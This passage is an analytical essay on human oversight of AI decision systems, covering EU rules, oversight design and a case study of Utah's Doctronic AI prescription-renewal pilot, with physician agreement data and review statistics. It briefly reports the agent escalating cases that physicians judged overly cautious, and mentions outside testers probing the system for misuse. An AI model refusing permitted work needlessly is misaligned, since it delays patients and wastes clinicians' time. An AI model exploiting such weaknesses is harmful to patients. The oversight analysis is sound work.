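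The fifth step is harder to establish. Durham police could say that officers made the final custody decision even though they frequently followed the HART tool, which fits Green's account, but nobody knows whether the police would have given up the tool if they hadn't been able to say so. The EU's approach to classification also removes one way of using oversight as an excuse, since adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a high-risk system. The US rule is more exposed to Green's objection because it treats the possibility of human review as a reason for less regulation.

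Amsterdam's welfare pilot came close to meeting the first half of Green's proposal. The city tested its model on live applications and stopped when the results were poor. It did less well on the second half because city council members learned of the project late.

### Designing oversight that expects people to fail

In 2024, the legal scholar Johann Laux accepted that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but treated this as a problem of institutional design. Democracies guard against unwise or dishonest officials by making them give reasons, limiting their terms, having groups take important decisions and letting courts review the results. Laux proposes applying the same "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee AI. At the lender, officers would record why they departed from the advice, rotate between tasks and have a colleague check some of their decisions.

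An institution can be more reliable than its members, so the fact that people often fail doesn't prove that oversight can't protect anyone. But this doesn't show that any particular arrangement works. Two officers who read the same incomplete file will tend to miss the same debt, much as Anthropic's testers added little to the automated check.

Spreading oversight across roles is a stronger reply, provided each person sees something different. Gaube and colleagues describe an operator who watches single outputs, an expert who handles borderline cases, developers who study the system over time, and a compliance officer who monitors whether the operators and developers communicate. Most of Green's evidence concerns people judging individual cases, so it applies less to an analyst who compares thousands of outcomes.

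Everyone involved may assume somebody else is responsible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models addresses this by dividing responsibility for severe risks into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code concerns model providers, but a lender could divide responsibility in the same way. Its board would oversee the risk, the head of lending would own it, the analyst would monitor it, and internal auditors would check that the others did their work. Each would also need the resources and access to information that the code requires.

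These replies don't remove the need for evidence, and Green seems right about that. The lender could collect some of it by testing its officers with deliberately wrong advice before and after launch. If the officers miss most of the wrong advice, better job descriptions won't make their approval a safeguard. Requiring democratic approval in addition to evidence makes more sense for a welfare office than for a private lender, because people can't take their welfare claim elsewhere.

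### Which stages the duties reach

The EU rules touch every stage of the agent's lifecycle, but they leave many of the choices to the organisation.

| Stage | Main duties in the EU | What the organisation mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | The provider states the intended purpose; public bodies and lenders that score credit assess the effects on people's rights | Whether to use an agent for this decision, and what it should predict |
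| Data | Training and test data meet quality criteria; the deployer's own inputs are relevant | What the agent can write to, and how old a payslip may be |
| Model | The provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements | Whether it passes a silent trial on local cases, and where the cut-off lies |
| Advice | Trained people can interpret and override the output | How many files each officer gets, and whether anyone measures her judgement |
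| Action and learning | People can stop the system; provider and deployer monitor it | Which actions need approval, and what the agent learns from overrides |

The amended Act makes it easier for lenders to get information from their suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Authorities can now fine companies that ignore this duty. A lender that builds its own agent could use the agreement to get details of known faults and notice of new versions.

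The choice of what to predict remains the largest gap. The US health program that predicted cost instead of illness could have met all five requirements in Article 14, since doctors could understand, question and override its scores. Finding the fault required comparing patients by race. The amended Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity if no alternative is adequate. Deployers may now use such data for the same purpose under strict conditions, but the amendment does not require them to look for bias.

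## One deployment followed through every stage: prescription renewal in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot instead of a doctor's office. Doctronic, a health company, developed and runs this agent. The agent collects facts about the patient, decides whether a renewal is appropriate, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

The law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited time to test a product. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the state's programme with Doctronic the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence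 Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title says "draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

### The use case: renewals from a fixed list

The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. The agreement limits renewals to 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

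Utah-licensed clinical experts reviewed the list before the launch and had several riskier drugs removed. Some of the remaining drugs were contentious. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, pointed to blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. By July, the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The office proposed stricter rules for other drugs.

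| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor; current laboratory results; a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every three months |
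| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a visit at day 90 |

This intended use is much more precise than the one Amsterdam published for its welfare model, but Utah, like Amsterdam, set no pass mark. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the agent approves requests and how often physicians agree with it, but doesn't specify what rates would be acceptable. The office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it hasn't said what would make it do so.

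### The data: what a dispensing record leaves out

A renewal goes through four steps.

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The agent checks the name, drug and dose, then searches Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
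3. It asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or escalates.

A dispensing record shows which drugs the patient received, when, and at what dose. A full health record can add laboratory results, blood pressure over time, new diagnoses, allergic reactions, and notes from a hospital that stopped or changed a drug. Suppose a man takes metformin for diabetes. A blood test last month showed that his kidneys were working poorly, and the hospital told him to stop taking the drug, but he misunderstood. His prescription still looks valid in the dispensing record, and he tells the agent that nothing has changed, so the agent has no conflicting information.

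The memorandum sets out three options.

| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| A: hard requirement | The agent renews only if it can retrieve the patient's health record, or if the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit |
| B: encouragement | The agent recommends sharing the record or booking the appointment; patients who decline give a reason and can still get a renewal |
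| C: no change | The pilot continues on the dispensing record and the patient's answers |

The office recommended B because it feared that A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who may need the service most. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. That figure overstates how many people A would shut out, because they could still take the free appointment.

The office also argued that other routes to a refill use no more information. For example, a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency 30-day refill from the pharmacy's own file. But the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that past results matter most in long-term illness.

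Its main safety argument is that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most, and that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase. The first claim is doubtful, because the memorandum itself names metformin and statins as drugs for which recent laboratory results are relevant, and both are on the list. The second applies only during the first phase, so Option B seems reasonable while a doctor approves each renewal, but much less so afterwards.

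The office expects B to produce useful data on why patients decline to share their records, but those data won't show how often a missing record leads to a wrong renewal. To find that out, a doctor could review requests from patients who do share their records, judging each one first from the dispensing record alone and then from the full record.

### The model: evidence from a different task

Before the launch, Doctronic's own scientists compared its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases where the two differed.

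These results are good, but they come from urgent care, not prescription renewals. An urgent-care clinician has to work out the cause of a patient's complaint, whereas a patient who wants a renewal may feel well, and the difficulty is noticing that a familiar drug no longer suits them. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have asked for data on refills before the launch.

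A silent trial on real renewal requests could have supplied those data. The pilot's first phase is a partial substitute, since no renewal reaches a pharmacy until a doctor approves it. But the doctor reviews a decision the agent has already made, so some of their agreement may come from automation bias.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also received a report of potential vulnerabilities from outside testers who tried to misuse the system, according to its page on the pilot's progress, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops keep the agent from dispensing controlled substances.

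### The advice: how often physicians agreed

In May the state released a data sheet on the first five months. The agent recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work. News reports differ on how often physicians agreed with the renewals, giving either 91% or 97%, because the data sheet includes two measures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first physician agreed in 91% of cases. When that physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

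For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Renew | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information collected | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

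The 91% is the better measure of agreement because second physicians saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. They overruled about two-thirds of the requests for more information (43 of 65), which suggests that doctors differ a good deal on renewals. Some second physicians might also have questioned a few of the 655 renewals that the first physician approved.

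Neither figure measures how many renewals were safe. The physicians based their judgments on the information the agent had collected, so a doctor reviewing the metformin request would probably have approved it too. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians' requests in the other 9% of cases included confirmatory laboratory results, which a full health record often contains.

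The reviewers also work for Doctronic, which gains if the pilot succeeds. This is a reason for the independent review that the state has since begun, though it doesn't mean the reviewers were lenient. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the sample was small.

The 31% of escalations that looked overly cautious caused some delay for patients and took some of doctors' time, whereas a wrong renewal can injure someone. The office called the caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would change the agent the physicians had tested, and the agreement does not require the review to restart when the model changes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor alters an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced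 at first.

### Three phases of release

Phased release means reducing human review in steps as evidence builds up. Utah is also using it for a second company, Nolla Health, which in October 2026 began a one-year pilot where AI issues new prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages of physician review.

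| Physicians' role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Accounts of Doctronic's phases conflict. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* puts the first phase at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Fierce Healthcare describes the second as a 10% sample. The signed agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients across all drugs and requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, also uses patient counts.

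The first phase doesn't end automatically at the 250th patient, because the state says Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. In early July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But the latest public report on the pilot's phase, from Fierce Healthcare, said it was still in phase one seven months after launch. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

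### What a clean review can show

Suppose physicians review all 250 patients and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not turn up in 250 cases. If each case independently has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

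(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Patients reviewed, with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 24 |

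These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Nolla's limit is higher, but its AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, so a typical mistake should do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit for 250 patients doubles to 2.4%. Reviewers can't see errors caused by facts missing from the file, and a reviewer who has approved dozens of routine renewals may check the next one less carefully. The formula further assumes that cases are independent, but many patients return for a second or third prescription, and 250 renewals from 100 people would provide less evidence than 250 from different people.

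With 250 patients in total, some of the nine drug classes may hardly appear in the reviews. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would mean 2,250 reviews. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients were spread evenly over the list, about seven would be taking one of those five, and finding no errors among seven patients is compatible with an error rate of 35%. The state could require a minimum number of reviews for each risky class before any drug in that class moves to the next phase.

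Sampling in the third phase is even less likely to find rare errors. Suppose the agent renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten are seriously wrong. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every interaction, which might catch more, but there are no published results for that check.

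### The medical board's request to suspend the pilot

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately. The signatories argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its test results with the board.

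The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They cited Doctronic's monthly reports and their own power to change or cancel the pilot, and they invited the board to examine the data with them. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

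The reply is convincing about the first phase, in which patients get at least the review that the board wants a doctor to carry out. It contains much less about the third phase, in which most renewals would go out without a doctor's review. A weakness of the board's letter is that it describes how doctors should handle refills, when according to the memorandum, covering clinicians often approve them from a queue with little individual review. Nobody has published a comparison of the agent's errors with those of ordinary renewals, so neither side can show which is safer.

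Delay can also harm patients. The memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic could prevent only the deaths that result from difficulty getting a renewal, and after three months the office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, told Perrone that such resistance comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Even if he is partly right, that doesn't answer the question about the third phase.

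### Who pays for a mistake

Under the agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, as long as the provider had no direct contact with the patient. This keeps the provider from being blamed for a decision they had little control over, but it leaves open who is responsible if a patient is injured.

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the reported $4 per refill, the cap would nearly always be $200. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and removing the other two provisions for renewals under the pilot.

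Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company is responsible for its AI's prescribing as a doctor would be. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. For Nolla, the state addressed liability before the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output and requires it to submit its user terms for review in advance.

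Federal law is also unsettled. The FDA exempts decision-support software only if a professional can review the advice, and the third phase would remove that professional from most cases. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### The four questions at each stage

| Stage | Who oversees | What they see | What they can change | Before or after the effect | Oversight |
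|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | The AI office, with clinical experts | The drug list and the company's plan | Which drugs and tasks are allowed | Before launch, with later removals | Strong on scope, weak on grounds for stopping |
| Data | The AI office | Which sources the agent uses | Whether it needs a full record | Reconsidered after launch | Weak |
| Model | The AI office | A company study of diagnosis, then monthly reports | Whether the pilot continues | Before launch, but for a different task | Weak |
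| Advice | Doctronic's physicians | What the agent collected and concluded | Each renewal | Before, in phase one | Strong for errors visible in the file, weak for missing facts |
| Action and learning | Physicians, pharmacists and the AI office | Reviews, complaints and reported harm | Later renewals and the rules | Mostly after | Untested without prior approval |

Pharmacists are the only group who can, in every phase, step in before the patient gets the drug. The agreement requires Doctronic to label AI renewals for them, and they can refer any of these renewals to a doctor. But Doctronic starts measuring how often pharmacists make these referrals only in the second phase, so the state may begin to depend on this safeguard while knowing little about it.

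Learning from harm is also difficult. About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious incidents, and the disagreements between the agent and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But Doctronic only has to report harm it knows about. If a patient on a renewed blood thinner goes to hospital with internal bleeding, the hospital may never find out that an AI renewed the prescription. The state could find some of this unreported harm by contacting a random sample of patients a month after their renewals.

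The state could also plant faulty requests among the renewals while physicians must still approve each one. The share physicians caught would show how much confidence to place in a first phase in which they found no errors.
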